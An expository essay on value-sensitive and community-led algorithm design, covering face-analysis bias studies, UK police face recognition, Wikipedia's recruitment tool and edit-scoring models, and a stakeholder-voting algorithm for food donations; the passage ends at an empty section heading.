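In a disability simulation, a non-disabled person might spend time in a wheelchair to learn what using one is like. Wittkower considers the practice discredited. Beginners lack the skills wheelchair users have developed, so the exercise makes wheelchair users seem less capable than they are. Beginners also tend to think of solutions that would restore something like walking. The philosopher Ashley Shew has pointed out that wheelchair users may be more interested in changing buildings than in devices for moving upright through existing ones.

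Wittkower accepts that the same objection applies to phenomenological variation, which also relies on imagination. People tend to picture someone else as themselves with one thing changed, and forget that a different life may have given that person different goals. The method could be worse than useless if designers overestimate their ability to imagine other lives.

Phenomenological variation is probably safest when used to decide what to test. A designer who suspects that the photo booth doesn't work for wheelchair users can ask some of them to try it, and may learn that the camera is fine but the curtain gets caught in the wheels. Wittkower illustrates the method with already known failures and reports no trial of it, so it is unclear how many new problems a team would find with it.

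### Measuring the gaps in face analysis

Face analysis is a good test of the theory because researchers can measure how often the software fails for each group. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru examined commercial programs that classified people in photographs as male or female. They first checked two existing sets of test photographs and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. A program could therefore score well on either set while doing badly on dark-skinned women.

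They therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had a wide range of skin colours and a high proportion of women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped as lighter or darker. They then tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the error rates.

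| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The overall figures hid most of the problem, and separate figures for sex and skin type would have hidden it too. The pattern remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at South Africa, whose photographs were consistent and clear, so the generally lower quality of photographs from the African parliaments is unlikely to explain it. All of Microsoft's errors on the South African photographs were on darker-skinned women. Skin colour itself may not be the cause, since the companies' training data may also have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman.

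After the study appeared, the companies it had tested updated their programs and substantially reduced the gaps, as *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts. Wittkower recommends this kind of repair, although the companies made it only after being publicly embarrassed. The updates did not help non-binary people, because software that offers only two answers has no correct one for them, however accurate it becomes.

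Large accuracy gaps still appear in some newer systems, but they depend heavily on the test. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that correctly classified 91.9% of men but 68.5% of women when the photographs were cropped tightly around the face. With a looser crop, the gap almost disappeared. Two related models made more mistakes with men. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), one classifier's accuracy on a set of AI-generated women's faces was 84.8% for those meant to look happy and 28.5% for those meant to look unhappy. The image generator may account for some of this difference, since it might not have produced what the prompt described.

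Test data remain a problem too. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) reports that none of the face datasets it examined, including those built to test fairness, had a significant share of people from the darker half of a ten-tone scale. For *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), Xiang, Andrews and colleagues collected 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, with consent and payment, and let people report their own pronouns and ancestry. The detailed labels allowed them to trace one model's lower accuracy for women to women's more varied hairstyles. This resembles phenomenological variation, but with real people instead of imagined ones.

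### When the police use face recognition

Face recognition compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person, so a mistake can make an innocent person a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software that British police use to search photographs of people they have detained. Researchers took new photographs of 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police photographs. In some searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any match above the chosen threshold was a false positive.

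| Group | Searches with a false positive, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives but found the right person in only 91.9% of the searches where a match was possible. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first almost every time. The stricter setting also produced a racial gap, with the software finding 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. As with the CV-screening model, somebody has to decide how many missed matches are worth accepting to avoid a false one.

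A false match puts at risk the people whose pictures are already in the police database, not the person in the new photograph. The people in the database are indirect stakeholders in VSD's sense. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results points out that a trained operator and an investigator check every possible match, and that police need other evidence before they act. These checks should prevent many mistakes, but the laboratory did not test how well they work.

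The bias lasted partly because the police wanted software that produced more potential suspects. Police forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer and had successfully lobbied to use the biased one, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it about the bias earlier in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The software was also out of date, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes improvements in the vendor's later versions. The government has since bought a different algorithm, which can run accurately at settings with no significant differences between groups,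 according to a second Home Office *Summary* (2025).

Another British case does not fit the idea of a disaffordance. Essex Police scan crowds for people on a watchlist. Computer Weekly reported that a Cambridge University study found their system significantly more likely to identify Black people correctly than people from other ethnic groups. A wanted Black person is therefore more likely to be caught than a wanted white one. Wittkower's broader definition of discrimination, as giving undue influence to a morally irrelevant characteristic, fits this case better than the idea of failed recognition does.

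According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force stopped using the system while it waited for a second study. That study, by the National Physical Laboratory, also found that the system was best at identifying Black men, but the difference was not statistically significant. The force then chose a threshold at which the laboratory had found no significant bias in either correct or false identifications.

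Newer technology alone may not close the gaps between demographic groups. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested eight face comparison systems on images of 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups. The newer systems were more accurate but no fairer. On passport photographs, results hardly differed between groups. On simulated security footage, the rate of false matches for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces was at least double the average, while European faces produced hardly any.

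These differences can distort evidence in court. Forensic laboratories convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio, which expresses how much more probable the score is if both images show the same person than if they show different people. Geradts found that using one conversion for everyone overstated the evidence for some groups and understated it for others, with about a fivefold difference between the extremes. Tests on real photographs confirmed the general direction of the bias, but its size is uncertain. A second image generator produced an effect only half as large.

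### Design justice

Wittkower leaves designers to decide what to do with whatever they find, whereas design justice would give much of that control to the people a design affects. *Design Justice* (Costanza-Chock, 2020) introduces this approach with the example of an airport body scanner. Before each scan, an operator presses a blue button for a man or a pink one for a woman, and the software compares the traveller's body with a statistical norm for that sex. Costanza-Chock is trans and non-binary, and the scanner flags the groin if the operator presses "female" and the chest if the operator presses "male". Either way, a physical search follows, and security staff have to decide whether a man or a woman should carry it out.

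This is close to a dysaffordance, except that the operator misdescribes the traveller, who never gets to answer. The scanner is also more likely to flag people in other groups, such as disabled people who use prostheses. Someone who belongs to several of these groups faces a greater risk than testing each group separately would suggest, as Gender Shades found with dark-skinned women.

The Design Justice Network grew out of a 2015 workshop in Detroit, where 30 designers, artists, technologists and community organisers began to write shared principles. Under the ten principles in the 2018 version, designers should put a design's effect on the community above their own intentions and check what already works locally before proposing anything new. They should act as facilitators, while the community leads the work and controls the result. By 2020, more than 300 people and organisations had adopted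 the principles.

Wittkower and Costanza-Chock both think that good intentions are not enough and that marginalised people often know things designers do not. They disagree mainly about who decides. A designer following Wittkower might notice the scanner's problem, consult trans travellers and find a way to remove the two buttons. The people running a community-led project could do the same, but they could also conclude that the airport should not use the scanner.

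The British police database shows why control matters. The test revealed the bias, but police forces that wanted more suspects had a say in the threshold and the people in the database did not. Better methods for imagining or testing different users would not have changed who had a say.

Putting communities in charge has its own difficulties. Sandra Braman, the book's series editor, mentions the pressures of people's daily lives and the range of skills that participation requires. Communities also disagree with one another. Everyone who flies has an interest in airport security, and the principles do not specify how to weigh trans travellers' objections against other passengers' fear of an attack. A developer working without a community partner also still needs a way to look for problems, and Wittkower's method provides one.

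One way to choose between the approaches is to ask whether people can go elsewhere, a test Wittkower uses to distinguish the dress from the job application. If they can, a designer-led process with good testing may be enough. People in a police database cannot go elsewhere, so they have a much stronger claim to a share of the control.

### What job seekers consider unfair

Before designers or communities can remove unfair treatment, they need to know what people experience as unfair. Anti-discrimination laws list certain traits, and software developers often test for only two or three of them. In *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment*, He, Deng and colleagues (2025) instead studied what job seekers complained about on r/jobs, a large Reddit forum.

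The researchers began with 216,441 posts from 2019 to 2023. Two researchers read 1,000 of these and marked the ones about fairness in hiring, then used these labels to train a program that picked out 28,567 posts from the full set. The team coded 870 posts by hand, adding new categories until no more appeared, and checked the result on another 100. They sorted the complaints into four themes: discrimination over personal attributes, judgements based on how people communicate or present themselves, misreadings of applicants' qualifications, and employers' greater power.

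Many of the complaints about personal attributes concerned familiar ones, such as age, sex, ethnicity, religion and disability. Others concerned traits that hiring research covers less often:

| Trait | Example of a concern |
|---|---|
| Appearance | Recruiters may reject people with unconventional hairstyles |
| Family | A mother wonders whether to mention her child in an interview |
| Location | An applicant from outside the area gets fewer replies |
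| Politics | An applicant fears that seeming conservative led to rejections |

Job seekers also knew that employers could infer traits they had not disclosed, such as age from a graduation date or ethnicity from a name. He and colleagues recommend hiding visual features that reveal such traits. They also recommend checking for bias on more traits and at more stages of hiring, since bias over appearance may arise in an interview, after a model has screened the CVs.

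The posts do not show how common discrimination is, because the forum's users are not a representative sample of job seekers and people who fail to get a job rarely learn the real reason. Some of the complaints might fail Wittkower's test. One applicant complained that an employer had turned them down for being unvaccinated, which could be unfair for an office job with no contact with the public but reasonable for work on a hospital ward. Still, the study is useful for deciding what to investigate, because a developer who tests only for sex and ethnicity would miss several of the users' concerns.

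Testing for discrimination based on the other traits creates a value tension. To find out whether a model disadvantages mothers or conservatives, testers need data on applicants' children and politics, which many applicants have good reason to hide. He and colleagues suggest asking people to donate such data for research, with informed consent and privacy protections. But the people who most fear discrimination may be the least willing to take part.

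The study followed VSD's three kinds of investigation, but the researchers used existing posts and did not speak to the people who wrote them. To keep searches from identifying these people, they removed usernames and paraphrased quotations. They plan to share a summary with the forum. Under the principles of design justice, sharing it then would be too late, because job seekers would see the recommendations only after the researchers had written them.

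## A recruitment algorithm and an edit-scoring model on Wikipedia

An earlier project on Wikipedia, which volunteers write and run, differed from the Reddit study of hiring complaints by surveying some future users before choosing an algorithm. *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) uses that project to present a version of VSD for algorithms.

### Why past decisions are not enough

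Zhu and colleagues object that a supervised model predicts a single target, which rarely covers everything that matters in a real problem. The past cases it learns from also contain past mistakes, and they don't show how people would like things to change. People also often refuse to use an algorithm even when it predicts better than they do.

Organisers of Wikipedia's military history group used to invite new members whose edits they happened to notice on their watchlists, the lists of articles an editor follows. A model trained on those invitations, like one trained on the hiring records, would have few examples of the people the organisers had missed.

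This objection applies to copying past decisions, which machine learning does not always do. The exploring model in the hiring study also used old records, but it chose a much more varied group of applicants than the recruiters had. Still, someone had to decide to build it that way, and they could not have derived that decision from the records.

Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design has five steps:

1. Identify the stakeholders, find out what they care about and look for trade-offs.
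2. Choose algorithms that suit those values, and build prototypes.
3. Work out with the community how to deploy the prototypes, recruit participants and collect feedback.
4. Deploy the algorithms and refine them in response to the feedback.
5. Evaluate acceptance, accuracy and impact.

Acceptance means that the algorithm fits the stakeholders' values, accuracy means that it solves the problem it was built for, and impact means that it benefits the community. Wikipedia's automatic anti-vandalism tools show why accuracy alone is a poor test. They efficiently find and undo bad edits, but many well-meaning newcomers left after the tools undid their work.

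Zhu and colleagues use "value" more loosely than VSD does, treating it as interchangeable with motivations, needs and interests. An organiser's preference for experienced recruits therefore counts as a value. This makes values easy to collect in a survey, but it leaves the method more open to the criticism that VSD cannot distinguish moral values from preferences.

### What the organisers wanted

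A WikiProject is a group of editors who work together on a topic such as medicine or video games. It can give newcomers help, things to do and some protection against having their work reverted. The number of projects had peaked at about 2,157, but only 506 were active in July 2017, and 12% of those had more than ten active members. The team wanted to build a tool that would find suitable recruits for WikiProjects.

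The team identified three stakeholders: newcomers, project organisers and Wikipedia as a whole. Nobody had studied what organisers wanted from recruitment, so the team posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 active projects, and 59 members of 17 projects answered. It relied on earlier research for the newcomers' point of view, so the people who would receive the invitations had no direct say at this stage, although the tool was partly for their benefit.

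Many of the organisers wanted help with recruiting but did not want software to do it for them. One wrote that the point was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm". These organisers also wanted to see a candidate's record and the reason for each recommendation.

The survey and the earlier research showed two trade-offs. Organisers tended to prefer experienced editors, while Wikipedia as a whole was losing beginners and needed to keep them. Organisers also thought the best sign of a good recruit was a history of editing articles on the project's topic, but a study of 15 years of records from more than a thousand projects had found that newcomers with personal connections to members did well too.

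To handle these differences, the team adapted VSD's value dams and flows. Fully automatic invitations were a dam because organisers strongly objected to them. Where preferences differed, the team built several versions. According to GroupLens, the researchers' laboratory, beginners were not the projects' most appealing recruits, but the team included them because Wikipedia needed to retain new editors.

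### Four ways to find a recruit

The team considered only people who had made at least five edits in the previous month, had fewer than 1,000 edits in total and had not yet edited a WikiProject's page. It called those with under 100 edits inexperienced newcomers and the rest experienced newcomers. It ranked the two groups separately because the experienced newcomers might otherwise have displaced the inexperienced ones from the list.

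Four algorithms then ranked the candidates for each project:

| Algorithm | What it measures | What it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Recent edits to the project's articles | Organisers' wish for people who already work on the topic |
| Category-based | Similarity between the editor's interests and the project's topic, across 12 broad subject categories | Newcomers' wish to find topics they like |
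| Bonds-based | Messages the editor has left on members' discussion pages | Newcomers' wish to work with people they know |
| Co-edit-based | Overlap between the articles the editor and the members have edited | Newcomers' wish to find like-minded collaborators |

The co-edit algorithm measures the similarity of two people by dividing the number of articles they have both edited by the product of the square roots of their individual totals. If a candidate has edited 16 articles, a member has edited 25 and they have four in common, their similarity is 4 / (√16 × √25) = 4/20, or 0.2. Without the division, a member who had edited thousands of articles would seem similar to almost everyone.

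The team had good reason to deploy cautiously. In 2013 Wikipedia's editors had rebelled over a new editing interface meant to help newcomers (MIT Technology Review, *Artificial Intelligence Aims to Make Wikipedia Friendlier and Better*, 2015). By 2017, under Wikipedia's rules, researchers who disrupted the site could lose the right to edit. So the team published its plan in advance, let organisers opt in, and explained the study in the *Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper.

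The team sent out four batches of recommendations over six months. After the first, organisers pointed out that some candidates were vandals or had been blocked from editing, so the team added a filter to remove them. The team also rewrote the explanations, which had described the research behind each algorithm, because organisers wanted to know why a particular person might be useful. After the second batch, it raised the standard for a match, so the rule-based algorithm required five recent edits to the project's articles instead of one.

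Another change is harder to defend. The team withdrew the category-based and bonds-based algorithms because some organisers did not understand the reasoning behind them. It later restored the category-based one with a better explanation, but Zhu and colleagues do not mention restoring the bonds-based one. That algorithm served newcomers who wanted to work with familiar editors, and the 15-year study supported it. Only the organisers filled in the feedback forms, and their confusion seems to have outweighed the benefit to newcomers.

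### What happened to the people they invited

Twenty-six organisers signed up, and 16 of them, representing 18 projects, actively used the tool. They received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. They also rated 229 of the candidates on a five-point scale.

| Algorithm | Average rating | Candidates invited |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 3.24 | 47% |
| Co-edit-based | 2.76 | 28% |
| Bonds-based | 2.33 | 22% |
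| Category-based | 2.36 | 16% |

The simplest algorithm, which was rule-based, did best, though its average rating was only slightly above the middle of the scale. Organisers had asked for people who already edited in their area, and this algorithm counts exactly those edits. The organisers' ratings are therefore good evidence of whether they accept the recommendations, but weaker evidence of who would make a good member.

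Organisers invited 34% of the experienced candidates and 32% of the inexperienced ones, although they had said they preferred experience. (These rates probably cover only the candidates they rated, since 100 invitations out of 385 is 26%.) Separate rankings gave inexperienced candidates a nearly equal chance of an invitation, but the invitations had very different results for the two groups.

The researchers compared how much each person edited the project's articles in the week before and the week after an invitation. Their main comparison group was editors whom the algorithms had matched to a project but who received no message and whose names no organiser saw. They also sent template invitations and thank-you notes to other matched editors chosen at random. The table shows the estimated fall in editing.

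| Group | Experienced newcomers | Inexperienced newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, received nothing (comparison group) | 62% | 82% |
| Invited by an organiser | 19% | 81% |
| Shown to an organiser but not invited | 67% | 91% |
| Invited by a researcher | 67% | 88% |
| Thanked by a researcher | 96% | 66% |
| Not matched to any project | 98% | 99% |

Activity fell in every group, partly because the researchers had picked people who were active at the time, and many new editors soon stop. Experienced newcomers invited by an organiser kept up far more of their editing than the comparison group, without editing less elsewhere on Wikipedia. An organiser's invitation made no measurable difference for inexperienced newcomers. None of the researchers' own messages had a statistically significant effect on either group, even where the percentages look far apart.

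The study had too few people to separate the effect of a personal invitation from the effect of organisers choosing whom to invite, so it does not establish that personal invitations work and templates do not. Organisers often looked at a person's record before inviting them, and may have picked people who would have kept editing anyway. If that were the whole explanation, the experienced editors they passed over should have done worse than the comparison group, which included both people organisers would have invited and people they would have passed over. Given how many candidates organisers invited, the gap should have been roughly 15 to 22 percentage points. The editors they passed over did 5 points worse, with a margin of error from 28 points worse to 19 points better.

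Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a better experiment. Organisers would first name everyone they would like to invite, and the researchers would then decide at random who received a personal invitation, a template, a thank-you note or nothing.

The result for beginners matters more for the method, because keeping beginners was the value at stake for Wikipedia as a whole. One beginner replied that they couldn't help because they couldn't find the project page. Zhu and colleagues think such people may first need somewhere to learn the basics. Talking with a few beginners during the opening step might have revealed this before the team built anything.

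The study shows that a small team can use the method on a live site without provoking widespread opposition. Nobody built a rival tool through an ordinary development process for comparison, so the study doesn't show that the method produces better algorithms.

### Scoring edits with ORES

One member of the team, Aaron Halfaker, had also created the Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES), a set of machine learning models that scored Wikipedia edits and articles. ORES went online in July 2015 and could estimate whether an edit was damaging and whether the editor had made it in good faith. MIT Technology Review explains that the models learned this from past edits that volunteers had labelled by hand. Separating honest mistakes from deliberate damage was meant to help beginners. If a harmful edit looked like an honest mistake, a tool could prompt the reviewer to message the editor.

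Most editors never dealt with ORES directly. Volunteer developers and staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, built tools that used its scores to highlight suspicious edits or revert them automatically. By 2020, ORES covered 42 languages.

Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Community in the Loop*, applied the first step of Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design to this existing system. They interviewed 16 people: seven editors, two volunteer developers, two outside researchers, and five people who had worked for the foundation or on ORES. Halfaker was interviewed and is also a co-author of the paper, though he took no part in analysing the interviews or writing up the results. Most of the editors were experienced because newcomers were hard to recruit.

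The researchers expected different groups to want different things, and were surprised to find no obvious conflict between them. They identified five values on which the groups agreed:

- ORES should reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia.
- People should have the final say.
- The tools should suit the different ways in which people work.
- The system should encourage a diverse range of editors, including newcomers, to take part.
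- People and algorithms should both be able to earn the community's trust.

When Smith and colleagues posted a draft on a Wikipedia forum, editors recognised the list as their own. Difficulties arose when someone had to act on all five items at once.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a model scores 1,000 edits, of which 40 are damaging. Precision is the share of flagged edits that are damaging, and recall is the share of damaging edits that the model flags.

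| Threshold | Edits flagged | Damaging edits caught | Good edits flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 144 | 36 | 108 | 25% | 90% |
| Medium | 56 | 28 | 28 | 50% | 70% |
| High | 15 | 12 | 3 | 80% | 30% |

Editors in the study preferred high recall, as long as a person checked each flagged edit. At the low threshold, a reviewer reads and decides on 144 edits instead of 1,000 and misses four damaging ones. The high threshold leaves fewer edits to review but lets 28 damaging ones through.

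The low threshold is unsuitable for a program that reverts edits automatically, because it would undo 108 good edits to remove 36 bad ones. A similar problem occurred on Spanish Wikipedia, where a developer built a bot called Patrobot that reverted any edit to which ORES gave a vandalism score above 0.5. Only about 25% of the edits above that score were vandalism, so about three out of four reverts were wrong. The raw score was evidently not a true probability. The bot ran for weeks, and the community had no way to turn it off.

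Halfaker advised choosing an acceptable precision first and then maximizing recall. The documentation explained how to do this, but a developer without a machine learning background might not know to look for it. ORES was open to everyone because Halfaker wanted people to experiment with it, and that openness also made Patrobot possible.

The tension remains even when a human has the final say. At the low threshold, a reviewer sees 108 good edits marked as suspicious, and may revert some of them when tired or in a hurry. The reviewing software can make this more likely. Huggle, a popular tool for reviewing edits, had no button for correcting an edit. Reverting was much easier, so reviewers often reverted edits that were nearly good.

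Reverting edits within seconds creates a similar conflict. It saves readers from seeing vandalism, but an honest beginner whose work vanishes that fast may not come back. One developer suggested leaving beginners' honest mistakes up for longer, since a formatting mistake that lasts an hour does little harm.

Some of the hardest choices, such as what information a model should use, come before anyone sets a threshold. Halfaker left people's "rap sheets", such as earlier warnings, out of the models because he thought they should score the edit, not how others had reacted to its author. He estimated that this nearly doubled the number of edits reviewers had to check, and he was still uneasy about having imposed that work on them. Yet the models did use editors' registration status and experience. Since most poor edits come from new or unregistered editors, this could count against everyone in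 those groups, including people with nothing on their record.

ORES's creator made these decisions largely alone, which worried him. He told the interviewers he wanted less power in the hands of "people who look like me". He was working on a way for editors to audit the models. *ORES-Inspect* describes an interface for such audits and reports that they are difficult partly because stakeholders have different priorities.

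### What replaced ORES

Wikimedia decided to shut down the ageing ORES servers in early 2024 and move to a newer system called Lift Wing. It moved the old models there too. *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*, an entry on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' public task tracker, describes the ORES models for Wikidata, a sister project, as still running on Lift Wing. When Lift Wing failed in February 2026, editors lost their filters for recent changes, according to a bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator (2026).

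For new work, however, Wikimedia has turned to Revert Risk models, which estimate the chance that someone will revert an edit. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop* offers them to tool developers as a more precise alternative to the old scores for damage and good faith.

The new target, whether an edit is reverted, is a step back towards learning from past decisions. Volunteers had labelled examples for ORES by judging whether an edit was damaging and whether it was made in good faith, whereas a revert shows only that some editor undid the edit. If reviewers used to revert beginners too readily, a model that predicts reverts will treat beginners' edits as risky.

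Halfaker, by then following the project from outside, raised this on a Wikimedia mailing list in September 2023. He said that a large body of research supported separating intentional from unintentional damage, and that in his preliminary results Revert Risk performed significantly worse than the old models for reviewing edits on English Wikipedia. He also asked whether he had missed a discussion with the community. Luca Toscano, an engineer on the machine learning team, replied that hardly anyone had asked about the old models in almost two years, that most had never been retrained, and that developers who had switched were happy.

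Chris (2023), a colleague of Toscano's, gave a better reason in the same thread. Building a separate model for each Wikipedia had taken years and had reached only about 33 of some 330 sites. A language-independent model can serve all of them, and a small team can keep it up to date. Wikimedia therefore faced a value tension between a finer distinction for the communities that already had models and some help for the roughly 300 that had none. Smith and colleagues' five values include reducing work and engaging diverse editors, but they don't rank the two, so the list could support either side.

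The same pressure affected the threshold. The old filters had several levels, from edits that might be bad to edits that were very likely bad. For Revert Risk, the team chose a single threshold of 0.95 for every Wikipedia. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*, developers could have aimed for the same precision on each site by using different thresholds, but these might have been hard to maintain. The 0.95 threshold may therefore produce more false alarms in one language than in another.

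Communities have more control over Automoderator, a tool that uses Revert Risk to revert edits automatically. Each community can set its own threshold (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2024), and administrators can switch the tool off, which nobody on Spanish Wikipedia could do with Patrobot. In April 2026, developers were working on a log-only mode (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026), which should let a community see what the tool would revert before allowing it to do so.

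Someone has to exercise this control. Many small Wikipedias have few active administrators, and trusted editors who patrol dozens or hundreds of sites do much of the work there. A proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator would let those global editors run Automoderator on small sites. They may be the only people available, but outsiders, some of whom might not read the language, would then be setting the threshold.

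Whoever is in charge also has to notice when something breaks. Around the time of the move to Lift Wing in 2023, Finnish Wikipedia's list of recent changes began to label almost every edit "very likely bad faith", according to a report on Wikimedia Phabricator. Anyone looking at the list could see that the labels were wrong, but an error that affected only beginners, or only one topic, would be much harder to spot.

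### Does a community have values it can state together?

Smith and colleagues' list suggests that it does. But they made the list by interviewing people one at a time and grouping their answers into themes, so nobody had to persuade anyone else or give up one value to get more of another. Hardly anyone would object to saving work, keeping humans in charge or being kind to newcomers, so agreement at this level may be easy to find and mean little.

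In *Power Distribution and Conflicts in Designing, Using, and Maintaining Algorithmic Socio-Technical Systems*, Park, Karahalios and colleagues (2022) put the assumption to a harder test in their own academic community. Large conferences in human-computer interaction choose student volunteers partly with an algorithm that makes a weighted random draw. CHI 2019, the field's main conference that year, accepted 175 of 1,204 student applicants, or about 15%.

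Park and colleagues interviewed 24 people with various roles in the process. They found the organisers interpreted and adjusted the algorithm's results to reflect the community's values and to make sure the group could do the job. Participants saw the algorithm as a check on the organisers' power, since a random draw is harder to skew in favour of friends or favourite students.

The researchers then asked the participants to help design the algorithm. The participants could not agree on which values it should prioritize, or even on what counts as a value. A team following Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design would be stuck at the first step because it would have no agreed values to turn into code.

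The two studies differ in ways that may explain their results. Conference places are limited, so giving one to a student means denying it to another, whereas a better vandalism filter can help nearly everyone on Wikipedia. Park and colleagues also asked people to set priorities, the step at which agreement over ORES had started to break down. Both studies are small, and academics may be more inclined than most people to argue about definitions. But decisions about jobs, benefits and bail are more like the conference case than the Wikipedia one, because they also involve winners and losers.

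The disagreement was harder to settle because the organisers ran the process and could alter its results, so their idea of a good group of volunteers counted for more than an applicant's. The recruitment tool on Wikipedia had a milder form of the same problem. Organisers answered the survey, rated the candidates and got the confusing algorithms removed, while information about what newcomers wanted came from the research literature.

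Participants in Park and colleagues' study suggested what they called value transparency, which means explaining why a decision was made more than how. A rejected student would learn, for instance, that the organisers had favoured people from countries that rarely send volunteers, and would not need to study the formula. The student could then challenge that reason. The organisers would still have to decide how much weight that aim deserves, either by choosing the weights themselves or by finding a rule for combining everyone's judgements, such as a vote.

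## A food-donation algorithm built from stakeholders' votes

Researchers in Pittsburgh tried using a vote to combine people's judgements about who should receive surplus food. When a shop or canteen has food to spare, the non-profit 412 Food Rescue picks a recipient, such as a pantry or shelter, and finds a volunteer to drive the food there. Its dispatchers made these choices by hand, and each might handle over 100 donations on a busy day. They often picked the most convenient recipient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

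*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes the value tension the organisation faced between equity (giving food to recipients in greater need) and efficiency (keeping journeys short). Donors are often in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest recipient would favour those areas.

In Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design, the designers make the trade-offs, but Lee and colleagues wanted the stakeholders to make them. Each participant built a model of their own judgement, and the models voted on every donation. Kahng, Lee and colleagues call this approach virtual democracy in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019). The approach developed from *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which applied it to dilemmas for self-driving cars.

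The project lasted a year and began with 23 participants: three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting one couple as a single participant) and six people from donor organisations. Fifteen completed every individual session. All but one were white. The clients who eat the food did not take part, because the researchers thought these clients knew too little about how the service worked and 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Staff at the pantries and shelters had to speak for them, although clients are the indirect stakeholders with the most to lose.

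### Modelling one person's judgement

The researchers first chose the features that the models could use. They drew on an earlier study of what stakeholders considered fair, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo's *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, and kept the factors that people had mentioned most often and that had reliable data:

- travel time from the donor
- the number of clients the recipient serves
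- income, poverty and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
- weeks since the last donation, and the number of donations in the past three months
- whether the food is a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat

The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might prompt prejudice about the clients' race, sex or age. This precaution was sensible, but it also meant that nobody could give an organisation priority because it was a shelter.

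Participants then answered 40 to 50 questions, each about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. Thirteen people later answered another 50 to 100.

From these answers, the researchers fitted a model to each person. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give the recipient a score. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model also adds random noise to the scores. In the version that Procaccia (2026), one of the researchers, teaches in a lecture, the probability that someone picks recipient x over recipient y is

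P(x over y) = Φ(β·x − β·y).

Here β is the person's list of weights, β·x is the score of x, and Φ uses the normal distribution (the bell curve) to convert a difference in scores into a probability. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the person's answers most probable.

Suppose a volunteer's model has only two features, travel time with a weight of −1 and poverty with a weight of 2. The model rescales both features so that 60 minutes and 60% poverty each count as 1. A pantry 12 minutes away in an area with 12% poverty scores −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2. Another pantry, 30 minutes away in an area with 36% poverty, scores −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so the model predicts that the volunteer will choose the more distant pantry 69% of the time.

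The researchers also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the weighted sum predicted answers best and was the easiest to explain. Its main weakness is that each feature can only steadily raise or steadily lower the score, so it cannot represent the preference several participants had for medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones.

Participants could also write explicit rules, giving points for each feature and testing the result on a few examples. Fourteen people then answered 50 new questions so that the researchers could compare the two methods. The fitted models predicted 83% of the answers on average and the written rules 78%, while guessing would get about 50%. Accuracy varied widely between people. For one volunteer, the fitted model was right only 56% of the time and the written rules 80%. After seeing how both models worked, ten of the 15 remaining participants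 chose the fitted model to represent them, and five chose their own rules.

### Who decides how much each group counts?

All but one participant thought some groups should have more say than others. The researchers averaged the participants' suggestions and divided each group's votes equally among its members.

| Group | Participants | Share of the vote | Share per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
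| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

Participants gave staff votes the most weight because staff run the service and know it best. Nearly everyone, including donors, gave donor votes the least weight because donors' involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

One employee's model therefore counts about five times as much as a recipient organisation's. This matters because staff put much more weight on travel time and the date of the last donation than on other factors, while the other groups weighted most factors more evenly.

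The weights came from the participants, but the researchers decided whom to recruit and how to combine the suggestions. They took a simple average, which gave each person an equal say over the weights, although almost everyone had rejected an equal say over the donations. A second vote on how to weight the first would also need a weighting rule, so somebody has to choose a starting rule. Clients might have chosen a different split, but they had no vote at either stage.

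### Combining the rankings

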